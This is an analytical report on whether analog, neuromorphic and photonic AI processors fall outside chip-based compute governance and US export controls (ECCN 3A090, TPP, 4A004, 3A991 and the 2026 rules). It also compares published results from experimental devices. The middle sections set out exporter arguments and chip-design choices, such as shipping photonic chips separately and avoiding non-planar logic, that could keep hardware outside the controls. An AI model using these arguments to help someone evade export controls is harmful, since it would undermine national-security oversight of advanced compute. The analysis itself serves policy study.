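# Could analog, neuromorphic or photonic hardware escape chip-based AI compute governance?

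## What does chip-based governance control, and how do these processors differ from ordinary AI chips?

Compute governance means pursuing AI policy goals by managing access to computing hardware and using information about it. "Compute" is short for computing power. Governments govern compute when they restrict exports of advanced AI chips, pay for researchers' computing time, or require developers to report very large training runs. These measures developed around digital processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that a few advanced factories make and data centers buy by the thousand.

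Other kinds of processor can do much of the same arithmetic as ordinary AI chips. Analog processors compute with physical quantities such as electric current. Photonic processors do part of their arithmetic with light, and neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, usually by sending signals as brief spikes. Interest in this unconventional hardware has revived because ordinary chips use a lot of energy moving data between memory and processor. Whether it could escape compute governance depends on what makes ordinary chips governable.

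### Four properties of AI hardware

The most widely used framework comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which identifies four properties that make hardware easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size and power consumption. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A standard eight-chip machine draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Such a load needs permits, a power supply and a very large building. Outsiders can find these buildings. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses satellite images and permits to track the largest sites in a public database, described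 in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Some data centers could still escape notice underground or inside other industrial facilities.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Most developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which can cut off their access. Algorithms can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

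Hardware is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and compare their specifications, such as operations per second. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, relied on this when it required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated in very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of these chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Sastry and colleagues tied this concentration to high-end chips, meaning those from manufacturing generations labelled 7 nanometers or below. The labels no longer match any physical dimension, but smaller numbers still indicate more advanced processes. They also treated concentration as supporting the other three properties, since a government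 can more easily find, withhold and count goods that come from very few suppliers. A processor that performed well without advanced factories would therefore weaken more than one of these properties.

### Multiplying with currents

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With N inputs and N outputs, this takes N² multiply-accumulate steps. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and by convention counts as two operations. A digital chip fetches the weights from memory as bits and does the arithmetic in transistor logic.

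Analog in-memory computing performs calculations where the weights are stored, without moving them. It usually uses a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small memory element at each crossing. Each element stores one weight as a conductance, a measure of how readily it passes current. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) explains how the crossbar multiplies and accumulates using two laws of circuit physics. The current through each element equals voltage times conductance (Ohm's law), which gives the product, and the currents that flow into a shared wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law), which gives the sum.

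Take a grid of two rows and two columns. The elements in the top row have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens (µS), and those in the bottom row 40 and 20. The inputs are 0.2 volts on the top row and 0.1 volts on the bottom row. The columns then deliver these currents, in microamperes (µA):

- Column 1: (0.2 V × 10 µS) + (0.1 V × 40 µS) = 2 µA + 4 µA = 6 µA
- Column 2: (0.2 V × 30 µS) + (0.1 V × 20 µS) = 6 µA + 2 µA = 8 µA

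The grid has performed four multiply-accumulates at once, which count as eight operations by the usual convention. A larger grid works the same way but performs more operations at once.

The inputs start out as digital numbers, however, and the outputs must be digital for the rest of the computer to use them. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) divides the process into five steps: digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages, the array multiplies, the wires add the resulting currents, analog-to-digital converters measure the totals, and digital circuits combine the results from several arrays. The analog-to-digital converters often account for up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the chip area.

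In a multilayer network, this overhead recurs at every layer. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem the "ADC wall", after analog-to-digital converters (ADCs): conversion can use more resources than the analog computation it serves. An ideal machine would stay analog until the final output, but noise and device variation would then have to remain tolerable across all the layers. Rewriting the weights also takes energy and time, and it wears out the resistive memory elements that many designs use. Designers therefore aim mostly at inference, which means running a finished model, because the weights can stay fixed.

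### Multiplying with light

A photonic processor encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of light. *LightMat-HP* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a beam passes through two modulators in a row. If the first lets through 50% of the light and the second 40%, then 20% comes out, which is the product of the two settings. To add numbers, the processor merges beams of different wavelengths, and a photodetector converts their total power into an electric current.

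Other designs use interference. A Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits a beam between two paths, delays one and recombines them, so that they reinforce or cancel each other. A mesh of these devices can apply a whole matrix to a set of beams as the light passes through. According to *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026), such a mesh uses energy mainly to generate the light, detect the outputs and tune the phases. In a diffractive processor, light spreads out from a patterned structure and overlaps with itself, and the pattern acts as the weights. The pattern is usually fixed, which limits the processor to one set of weights.

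The electronics around a photonic processor are hard to remove. Gong and colleagues point out that no mature optical memory exists, so electronic circuits must hold the data, control the modulators and digitize the results. In dense designs, the number of control voltages typically rises with the square of the matrix size, according to *A 128-Channel 0.2–8.2 V Calibrated DAC IC*, so a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns would need roughly a million. Gong and colleagues' prototype also relied on digital electronics for precision. It multiplied accurately only up to about 5 bits, so they cut longer numbers into short slices, multiplied the slices optically and added the products digitally.

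*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a working photonic chip with nine inputs and three outputs, installed in a standard server rack. An ordinary processor generates the inputs and weights, a programmable digital chip routes them, and converters sit on both sides of the optics. The optics performed 97.5% of the computation in one test network and 99% in another, but the converters and amplifiers used most of the power.

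Its speed is still easy to express in the usual units. With nine inputs and three outputs, it performs 27 multiply-accumulates per step, or 27 billion per second at a billion steps per second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the total is 54 billion operations per second, far below the thousands of trillions that Nvidia quotes for a leading GPU.

### Computing with spikes

"Neuromorphic" describes a design approach more than a physical medium. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists its typical features, including memory placed close to computation, information carried by sparse spikes, and local learning.

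Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2, for example, has 128 cores and can simulate about a million neurons. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes what happens inside a core. Spikes arrive from other cores, and the core multiplies them by its stored weights and adds up the results. A small program then updates the state of each neuron, and neurons that meet their firing condition send out new spikes. The multiplication and addition are matrix arithmetic, as on ordinary AI chips, but the core can do less of it. If only 50 of 1,000 inputs spike, it can in principle skip the weights for the other 950.

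Some neuromorphic chips can also adjust their weights on the chip itself. Under one common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. The update needs only information available at that connection. In practice, though, most neuromorphic processors still run models trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

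Neuromorphic chips can be analog, digital or a mix of the two. Carver Mead's group at Caltech began the field in the 1980s with analog circuits whose equations resembled those of biological neurons, and some later systems, such as BrainScaleS, still combine analog neurons with digital communication. But *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* classes IBM's TrueNorth, Manchester's SpiNNaker and the original Loihi as fully digital, and Loihi 2 is also digital. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, gives two reasons for going digital: such chips can use the most advanced manufacturing processes, and they behave consistently from one copy to the next. Using those processes keeps the best digital neuromorphic chips close to the supply chain that already makes GPUs.

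### Mortal computation

Copies that behave identically are normal in computing. In a 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton questioned whether AI needs them. Standard training, called backpropagation, sends error signals backward through the network and requires an accurate model of what each layer did. Hinton's algorithm instead makes two forward passes, one with real data and one with false data. Each layer adjusts its weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. Because the algorithm doesn't need an accurate model of each layer, it can train hardware whose exact behavior nobody knows.

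The drawback is that the result may work only on the device that learned it. Hinton named this mortal computation. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) quotes Hinton's explanation that such a computation "dies with the hardware", and contrasts it with ordinary software, whose fixed instructions can run on any compatible machine.

The two-by-two grid shows why copying trained settings between chips fails. Suppose that on chip A the element meant to hold 40 µS always comes out 10% too high. Training on chip A lowers its setting to about 36.4 µS, so the real conductance is 40 µS and the first column gives the correct 6 µA. On chip B the corresponding element comes out 5% too low, so the same setting produces about 34.5 µS and the column gives 5.45 µA, an error of 9%. The copied setting corrects for a flaw that chip B does not have. A large network has billions of weights,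 and its errors pass from layer to layer.

Ulmann and colleagues accept that developers using analog crossbars must train a model, or at least fine-tune it, on the specific system that will run it, and may have to recalibrate later as the weights drift. They also describe equilibrium propagation, a training method that suits such hardware. The circuit settles once freely and once with its outputs nudged toward the right answer, and each weight then changes according to the difference in voltage across its own element between the two runs. Hinton suggested passing on what one device has learned through distillation, in which a second device trains on the first one's outputs. This transfers the behavior approximately, but requires another round of training for every device.

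Analog hardware does not have to be mortal, though. Meyer and colleagues measured and corrected for each modulator's response, and they trained their networks to tolerate general noise instead of the quirks of one chip. Their processor then ran the networks without chip-specific retraining. They conclude that the method supports portability between devices, which is plausible, but their results come from a single small processor. Mortality looks more like a design choice than a law of analog physics, since engineers can either use calibration to keep programs copyable or give up copying to save energy. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm (2023)* describes the second option as giving up programs that copy naturally to millions of machines in return for large energy savings. Digital neuromorphic chips avoid this trade-off because their stored weights copy exactly.

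### Three meanings of "escape"

The claim that such hardware could escape compute governance can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Escaping chip-based governance may mean that factories outside the controlled supply chain could make the hardware. Whether they could depends on the machines and materials needed for the whole system. Meyer and colleagues' optical chip came from a silicon photonics line at imec, a Belgian research center, but it depends on a digital chip, converters and a host processor. A country that could make the optics would still need to obtain the electronics.

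Escape may also mean that regulators do not count the hardware or cannot see it in use. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that training-compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act, do not apply to neuromorphic systems, because they work in spikes and do nothing when no spikes arrive. The paper adds that an auditor cannot easily inspect weights that keep changing during use.

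The argument about auditing is stronger than the argument about counting. A Loihi 2 core multiplies and accumulates, so an engineer could count its operations, but would have to choose between the number that occurred and the larger number that an ordinary chip would have needed for the same task. Where developers train a model on GPUs first, the usual count includes that training run anyway. Outside observers could also misjudge a site's compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines compute as the capacity of the AI-specialized chips that its researchers estimate are at a site. A building full of unfamiliar processors would still draw power, but compute estimates that assumed GPUs could be far off.

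Finally, the hardware may fall outside a legal definition. The most important US definition is in ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips on the export-control list that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A processor could be made by TSMC and installed in a well-known data center, yet still fall outside that entry. The entry could also cover a photonic chip that a country is able to build for itself, in which case export rules could not keep the chip from that country. BIS can close a gap in its definitions by amending them, but it cannot close a gap in the supply chain that way.

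## Do US export-control metrics count analog, neuromorphic and photonic chips?

The first version of ECCN 3A090, which BIS published in October 2022, counted all three kinds of chip. A year later BIS rewrote the entry to cover chips with "digital processing units", and it has kept that wording. A digital neuromorphic chip still falls under the entry if it is fast enough. An analog or photonic chip may also fall under it, depending on how BIS reads "digital" and how much ordinary logic is on the chip.

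### The 2022 entry

In the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set two conditions for controlling a chip. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, not counting volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. It also needed a processing score of at least 4,800. For digital units, the score was trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units, clause a.3 set the score at TOPS multiplied by 8. Another clause added the scores together for chips with both kinds of unit.

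A current or a beam of light has no bit length. The fixed multiplier of 8 avoided this practical difficulty by treating every analog unit as if it worked on 8-bit numbers.

BIS also defined a "primitive computational unit", whose operations it counted, as something that received one or more inputs, produced one or more outputs and could hold adjustable weights. Each time the unit updated an output from N inputs, it performed 2N − 1 operations. The definition applied regardless of physical medium, and BIS's examples included artificial neurons, spiking units, and processing units that use photonics, analog memory or memristors (components that store a value as an electrical resistance).

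### The 2023 formula

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the data-transfer condition and all four scoring clauses. It replaced them with one metric, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 reflects the convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

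The formula uses a chip's peak rate, which BIS calculates as if every unit were busy, so skipping silent inputs doesn't lower a neuromorphic chip's score. A designer might argue that a core receiving one-bit spikes only adds weights and never multiplies. This argument is weak, because adding a weight gives the same result as multiplying it by one and then adding it. The 2022 definition ruled the argument out.

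When commenters complained that the 2022 rule was too complex, BIS replied that it was "changing the text of ECCN 3A090 to simplify the calculations required". It also said it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the new parameters. BIS didn't mention analog units in either reply. Simplicity explains why one formula replaced four clauses, but not why BIS used the word "digital", since the same formula could have applied to any unit that multiplies and accumulates.

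The new entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and the applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | No requirement |
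| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers.

The density tests do not work for a chip that has only planar transistors, because its applicable die area is zero and dividing by zero gives no density. A data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimeters has a density of 6 if its transistors are non-planar, which puts it in paragraph a.2. If the same chip had only planar transistors, none of the four paragraphs would apply unless its TPP were 4,800 or more.

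Mixed packages can have the opposite problem. Suppose a planar analog die with a TPP of 2,000 shares a package with a 100-square-millimeter non-planar controller. If the analog operations count, the formula divides the whole package's TPP by the controller's area alone, giving a density of 20. A designer wanting to stay outside the entry would therefore have good reason to avoid non-planar logic.

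### A hypothetical analog array

One example is a crossbar with 1,024 rows, 1,024 columns, and 8-bit inputs and outputs. It updates all its outputs 300 million times a second.

- Multiply-accumulates per update: 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576
- Multiply-accumulates per second: 1,048,576 × 300 million ≈ 314.6 trillion
- Operations per second: 314.6 trillion × 2 ≈ 629 trillion, or 629 TOPS
- TPP: 629.1 × 8 ≈ 5,033
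- Data in and out: (1,024 + 1,024 bytes) × 300 million ≈ 614 GB/s

Meyer and colleagues' photonic processor performs 54 billion operations per second, so its TPP would be below 1 even if its inputs counted as 8-bit numbers.

The 2022 entry covered the hypothetical array. Its score under the 2N − 1 rule is about 5,031, slightly lower than its TPP. Exporters also had to count each adjustable weight as an input, which would double the score to about 10,064. Both scores exceed the 4,800 threshold, and the array's data traffic is just above the 600 GB/s threshold. But the entry counted only traffic with chips other than volatile memory, so it would not have covered an array that exchanged all its data with ordinary memory chips.

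The 2022 entry's transfer condition was a poor fit for in-memory computing, which is designed to avoid moving data. If two of these arrays were on one chip, each running at half speed, with the outputs of one fed directly into the other, the processing score would be unchanged. But the chip would exchange only 307 GB/s with the outside, so the 2022 entry would not have covered it. BIS dropped the condition in the 2023 entry, which made the control broader in this respect.

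Under the 2023 entry, the array's TPP of 5,033 is enough for paragraph a.1, whatever transistors it uses, if it counts as digital. The margin is small and depends on precision. If the hypothetical array used 5-bit inputs and weights, about the limit of Gong and colleagues' photonic prototype, its TPP would fall to about 3,146, and with planar transistors it would escape the entry even if BIS considered it digital. The 2022 entry used a multiplier of 8 at any precision, but sending 5-bit numbers would also have cut the array's traffic to 384 GB/s, below the old transfer condition.

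### Is an analog array "digital"?

The BIS entry refers to "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" but doesn't define a digital processing unit. An exporter who wanted to ship an analog array without a license could start by arguing that, in the ordinary meaning of the words, an element that multiplies by passing a current is not digital, even if the converters around it handle digital numbers.

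The exporter could then point to the history. In 2022, BIS wrote separate clauses for digital and analog units. In 2023, it removed the analog clause and kept the word "digital", which looks deliberate. In the same 2023 rule, BIS stated that the "computers" in 4A090, the companion entry for machines containing 3A090 chips, include digital, hybrid and analog computers, but it put no such statement in 3A090 itself.

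The first argument for covering the array is a note to entry 3A090 that lists neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips the entry includes. It was Note 1 in 2023 and is Note 3 in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprinted the entry in full. The list is consistent with either covering the array or not, because both kinds of processor can be fully digital and BIS used the same list in 2022, when analog units had their own clause.

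The formula gives better support for counting non-digital units, because BIS defined TPP as a sum over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without limiting it to digital ones. On one reading, a chip needs at least one digital processing unit to fall under the entry, but then all its processing units count. Suppose the hypothetical array shares a chip with a small digital processor that has a TPP of 50. If both count, the total is 5,083 and the chip needs a license wherever 3A090.a requires one, whereas the total is only 50 if the array is excluded.

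This reading fits the text well, and it would cover the many analog chips that use digital circuits to combine their arrays' results. BIS would still have to treat those circuits as processing units, which is easier for a programmable processor than for a row of simple adders. If an array has only converters around it, the exporter probably has the better argument that the entry doesn't cover it.

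Photonic systems could avoid the controls more simply, because their optical and electronic parts are often on separate chips, as in Meyer and colleagues' system. A company could export the optical chip alone, with no digital processing unit on it. The digital controller would fall under 3A090 only if its own TPP were high enough, and moving data to and from the optics requires much less arithmetic than the optics perform. 4A090 would not cover the assembled machine either, because it applies only when at least one chip inside the machine meets the limits of 3A090.a.

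Digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 have no such argument available, and only a low TPP would keep them outside the entry.

### Other entries that could apply

A chip that falls outside 3A090 may still need a license under another entry. The most relevant is 4A004, which covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" of any speed, and components specially designed for them. BIS controls these machines for national-security reasons, but defines them narrowly.

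BIS defines neural computers as devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change "the weights and numbers of the interconnections" in response to earlier data. A neuromorphic chip that learns and rewires itself would meet this definition, but one that only runs a model trained on GPUs, as most do, probably would not. Because the definition depends on what the hardware can do, a chip with built-in learning might qualify even if its users never turned the feature on.

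The same entry defines optical computers as those that use light to represent data and whose logic elements are "based on directly coupled optical devices". A mesh in which light passes straight from one interferometer to the next comes close to fitting this definition. It is harder to apply to the many photonic designs that turn light back into current after every layer.

Parts of a photonic processor may fall under 3A001.i, which covers electro-optic modulators designed for analog signals. In a photonic processor, these modulators write numbers onto a beam of light. To be covered, a modulator must lose no more than 3 decibels of light (about half), operate above 10 gigahertz, and have a low half-wave voltage, which is the voltage needed to shift the light's phase by 180 degrees. For modulators that reach 20 gigahertz or more, that voltage must be below 3.3 volts when measured at 1 gigahertz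 or less. A processor that takes a billion steps a second does not need such fast modulators, so its maker could choose slower ones that 3A001.i does not cover.

Another paragraph, 3A001.c.3, covers devices that process signals or images directly using interactions between sound waves and light. It lists convolution, a standard operation in image-recognition networks, among their functions. The paragraph has no speed threshold and does not require the device to be digital, so BIS already controls one kind of analog optical processor by its physical method. It applies only to devices that use sound waves in processing, which the usual modulators and interferometers do not require.

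The broadest of these entries is 3A991.p, which covers integrated circuits that no other entry specifies. It applies to any such chip that performs at least 8 TOPS or transfers at least 150 GB/s, and it does not contain the word "digital". The hypothetical array performs almost 80 times the TOPS threshold. Its converters, if exported separately, could also fall under 3A991.c, which covers 8-bit analog-to-digital converters that produce more than 200 million readings per second. With one converter per column, each would produce 300 million.

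The controls on 3A991 items are much weaker, though. BIS applies them for anti-terrorism reasons, and in 2022 it listed Iran, Syria and North Korea as the destinations that needed a license on those grounds. An exporter could generally send a 3A991 chip to a civilian buyer in China without a license, unless a separate restriction on the buyer or the use applied. Reclassifying the array from 3A090 to 3A991 would therefore remove most of the controls that matter for AI.

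### The January 2026 memory test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a second hardware measure, total DRAM bandwidth, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). DRAM is the memory that usually holds a model's weights while a GPU runs it, and its bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with that memory. BIS previously reviewed applications to export controlled AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

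DRAM bandwidth affects a GPU's usefulness in a way that TPP doesn't measure, because a GPU can't use all its arithmetic capacity if weights arrive too slowly from memory. An analog array already holds its weights, and BIS counts only traffic between the processor and DRAM chips, so reading weights inside the array adds nothing to the measured bandwidth.

The hypothetical array uses about a million one-byte weights in each update and performs 300 million updates a second. An ordinary processor that fetched every weight from DRAM for each update would need about 315,000 GB/s of bandwidth, or 48 times the limit. Real GPUs need far less because they keep data in on-chip memory and use each weight for many inputs at once. The array needs no DRAM bandwidth for its weights, and it would need 614 GB/s if all its inputs and outputs passed through DRAM. A chip with four such arrays would have a TPP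 of about 20,130 and would still pass both tests.

Digital chips that keep their weights in on-chip memory also benefit from this gap. Its use to exporters is limited, because the test applies only to chips that already need a license, and passing it leads to a case-by-case review that doesn't guarantee approval. The applicant must also have an independent US laboratory confirm the chip's specifications and show that US buyers can get enough of the product.

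The sales limit could be the hardest condition for a new kind of processor to meet. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. A start-up with no American sales of its analog chip could export none to either place under this policy.

### The text in force in late 2026

The 2023 definition appears to remain in force. The February 2025 reprint kept "digital processing units", the TPP formula and the same area rule for performance density. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only a date in one of the entry's notes. A larger revision took effect on November 19, 2026, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)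 does not list a new definition of covered processors among the main changes.

One of the notes that changed in November could indirectly cover some unconventional chips. Since 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers if they come from processes labelled 16/14 nanometers or below, or have non-planar transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed companies to overcome this presumption with an approved designer's statement of the chip's TPP and density, or by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced these options for designers in countries where AI chips require a license.

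Transistor counts are a poor guide to analog performance. Even with ten transistors at every crossing, the hypothetical array would have only about 10 million, and the chip would reach 30 billion only if the surrounding circuits had almost 3,000 times as many. The presumption could still delay an analog chip made on an advanced process, but it would not affect one made with older planar transistors.

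The meaning of "digital" also matters beyond individual shipments. The November rule is the first to require a license for advanced chips going to data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the requirement applies above a total TPP of 12 million. About 2,400 of the hypothetical arrays would reach that figure if they counted as 3A090 chips. Otherwise, the operator could install any number without a license under this rule.

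US officials have replaced a computing metric before when it stopped fitting the hardware. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records their complaints about an earlier measure, CTP. They said it was needlessly complicated, did not distinguish between computer architectures and arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. For analog chips, BIS could restore its 2022 clause, which assigned a fixed 8 bits to units that have no bit length, and adapt it to the TPP formula.

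## Can such hardware do frontier AI work, and can it be made without controlled tools?

None of the best-documented devices of 2025 and 2026 comes close to training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Most run small models that developers trained on digital computers. Several use manufacturing processes old enough to fall outside the main US controls, but the photonic processor with the best results on ordinary neural networks does not.

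### Devices and their results

That processor comes from the US company Lightmatter. According to the company's *A New Kind of Computer*, it combines six chips in one package, with 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components, and performs 65.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) adds that its four optical cores each hold a 128 × 128 matrix and sit on control chips made with a 12-nanometer process. Running the image-recognition network ResNet-18 without retraining, the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a standard set of small images.

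The networks Lightmatter ran are small, though the company calls them state-of-the-art. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) identifies the language model as BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million parameters. Frontier language models have at least tens of thousands of times as many.

Lightelligence, a Shanghai-based company, has a rival processor called PACE, with more than 16,000 photonic components and a 28-nanometer control chip. PACE multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. Liu and colleagues at the company report that it solved certain optimization problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. Solving these problems means finding the best combination of many two-way choices, and a controlled amount of noise helps the search. Neural networks usually need low noise, so the speed-up doesn't apply to them.

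Microsoft's analog optical computer goes further in avoiding digital steps. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine in which 16 tiny lights encode the inputs, liquid-crystal modulators hold 256 weights at 9-bit precision, and 16 photodetectors add up the light. Analog circuits process the sums and feed them back to the lights every 20 nanoseconds until the values settle. The team trained networks on a digital simulation of the machine, then used the hardware to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. Its answers matched the simulation's on 99.8% of the test images. However, the optics held only about 2% of each network's weights. Reducing a 784-pixel image to 16 inputs took 12,544 digital weights, and the output stage took another 160.

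*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Peking University that solves equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix and x is the unknown. The system uses resistive memory from a commercial 40-nanometer process. One analog circuit finds a rough answer, accurate to about 2.4 bits in one test. Other analog arrays multiply that answer by A to find the remaining error, and the first circuit then solves for a correction. After ten rounds, the system had inverted a 16 × 16 matrix to 24-bit precision.

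News reports compared this device with Nvidia's H100 GPU, but the comparison rests on a projection. Zuo and colleagues wrote that their approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput of digital processors, and the South China Morning Post reported that this would require "future improvements". The application they tested was wireless signal detection, not a neural network. They mention a possible use in training, because some training methods invert a matrix that describes the curvature of the error with respect to the weights. For a model with N weights, that matrix has N² entries, so large models would need drastic approximations.

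The largest model on any of these devices ran on IBM's NorthPole, a digital neuromorphic chip. Kashif and colleagues describe a server with 16 NorthPole cards running a 3-billion-parameter language model with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (the values that pass between layers). They cite NorthPole's efficiency to argue against compute thresholds, but the chip multiplies ordinary 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is as easy to calculate as a GPU's. The efficiency comparison with GPUs was also uneven, because the GPUs used 16-bit activations.

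Training on these photonic devices has happened only at a very small scale. *Versatile silicon integrated photonic processor* (2025) reports both training and inference on a photonic chip called LightIn. The network had one layer, and the data were four measurements from each of 150 flowers.

### What the performance figures hide

The table gives rough TPP values for the devices with published speeds, as if their analog operations counted toward TPP. It assumes 8-bit inputs for PACE, LightIN and the 262-TOPS accelerator, and one matrix multiplication every 3 nanoseconds for PACE. The speed of LightIN, a photonic chip, comes from the 2026 paper *LightIN*, and the 262-TOPS accelerator comes from *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025).

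| Device | Operations per second | Bit length | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262-TOPS accelerator | 262 trillion | 8 | 2,096 |
| Lightmatter | 65.5 trillion | 16 | 1,048 |
| PACE | 2.7 trillion | 8 | 22 |
| LightIN | 1.92 trillion | 8 | 15 |
| Microsoft, current | 0.026 trillion | 9 | 0.23 |
| Microsoft, one projected module | 16,000 trillion | 8 | 128,000 |

All the existing devices score below the 4,800 threshold, while an H100 scores about 16,000. Lightelligence reports that its newer card, PACE 2, has a 128 × 128 matrix. With 8-bit inputs, the card would have to apply that matrix about 18 billion times a second to reach 4,800.

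The ranking is a poor guide to usefulness. The 262-TOPS accelerator has twice Lightmatter's score, but it was tested on recognizing handwritten digits, with 92.14% accuracy, and detecting one kind of network attack. LightIN's speed comes from a tiny 4 × 4 matrix and a very high assumed data rate. Each multiplication takes 32 operations, so 1.92 trillion operations per second means 60 billion multiplications a second, or 30 billion if the chip works in both directions at once. Microsoft's score is also a peak rate. Its digit classifier settles in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team read the result over 6.4 microseconds, about 36 times as long, to reduce noise.

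Splitting numbers into low-precision slices also makes TPP ambiguous. Zuo and colleagues needed 96 analog multiplications with 3-bit weights to multiply one 12-bit matrix by a 12-bit vector. Counting each analog multiplication at 3 bits would give 24 times the TPP of counting the single 12-bit multiplication. Their equation-solving circuit is even harder to score because it settles into a solution instead of performing a sequence of multiply-accumulates.

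Some optical "operations" also can't be reprogrammed. Suppose a piece of frosted glass mixes a million input beams into a million outputs, 1,000 times a second. Counting this as matrix multiplication gives a TPP of 16,000 at 8 bits, even though nobody can choose the matrix.

The last row of the table is a projection by Kalinin and colleagues for a planned machine that would hold 100 million weights in 25 modules and use 800 watts. Each module would score nearly 27 times the threshold if BIS treated it as a chip with digital processing units. The machine could run that fast only while the weights stayed fixed, because its liquid crystals change far more slowly than its lights.

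Published energy figures for photonic hardware can also be misleading. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists Lightmatter's efficiency as 65.5 TOPS per watt, but that number is the processor's total speed in TOPS. Dividing it by the processor's power gives about 0.8 TOPS per watt. Kalinin and colleagues put the latest GPUs at up to 4.5 TOPS per watt for 8-bit numbers, and GPUs typically run about half as fast at 16 bits. Lightmatter's processor is therefore less efficient than a current GPU. *What is next for LLMs?* claims that the best photonic systems are already orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than electronic ones, but its comparison table lists an Nvidia GPU at 0.63 TOPS per watt, far below the 4.5 reported for the latest GPUs.

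### Obstacles to frontier training

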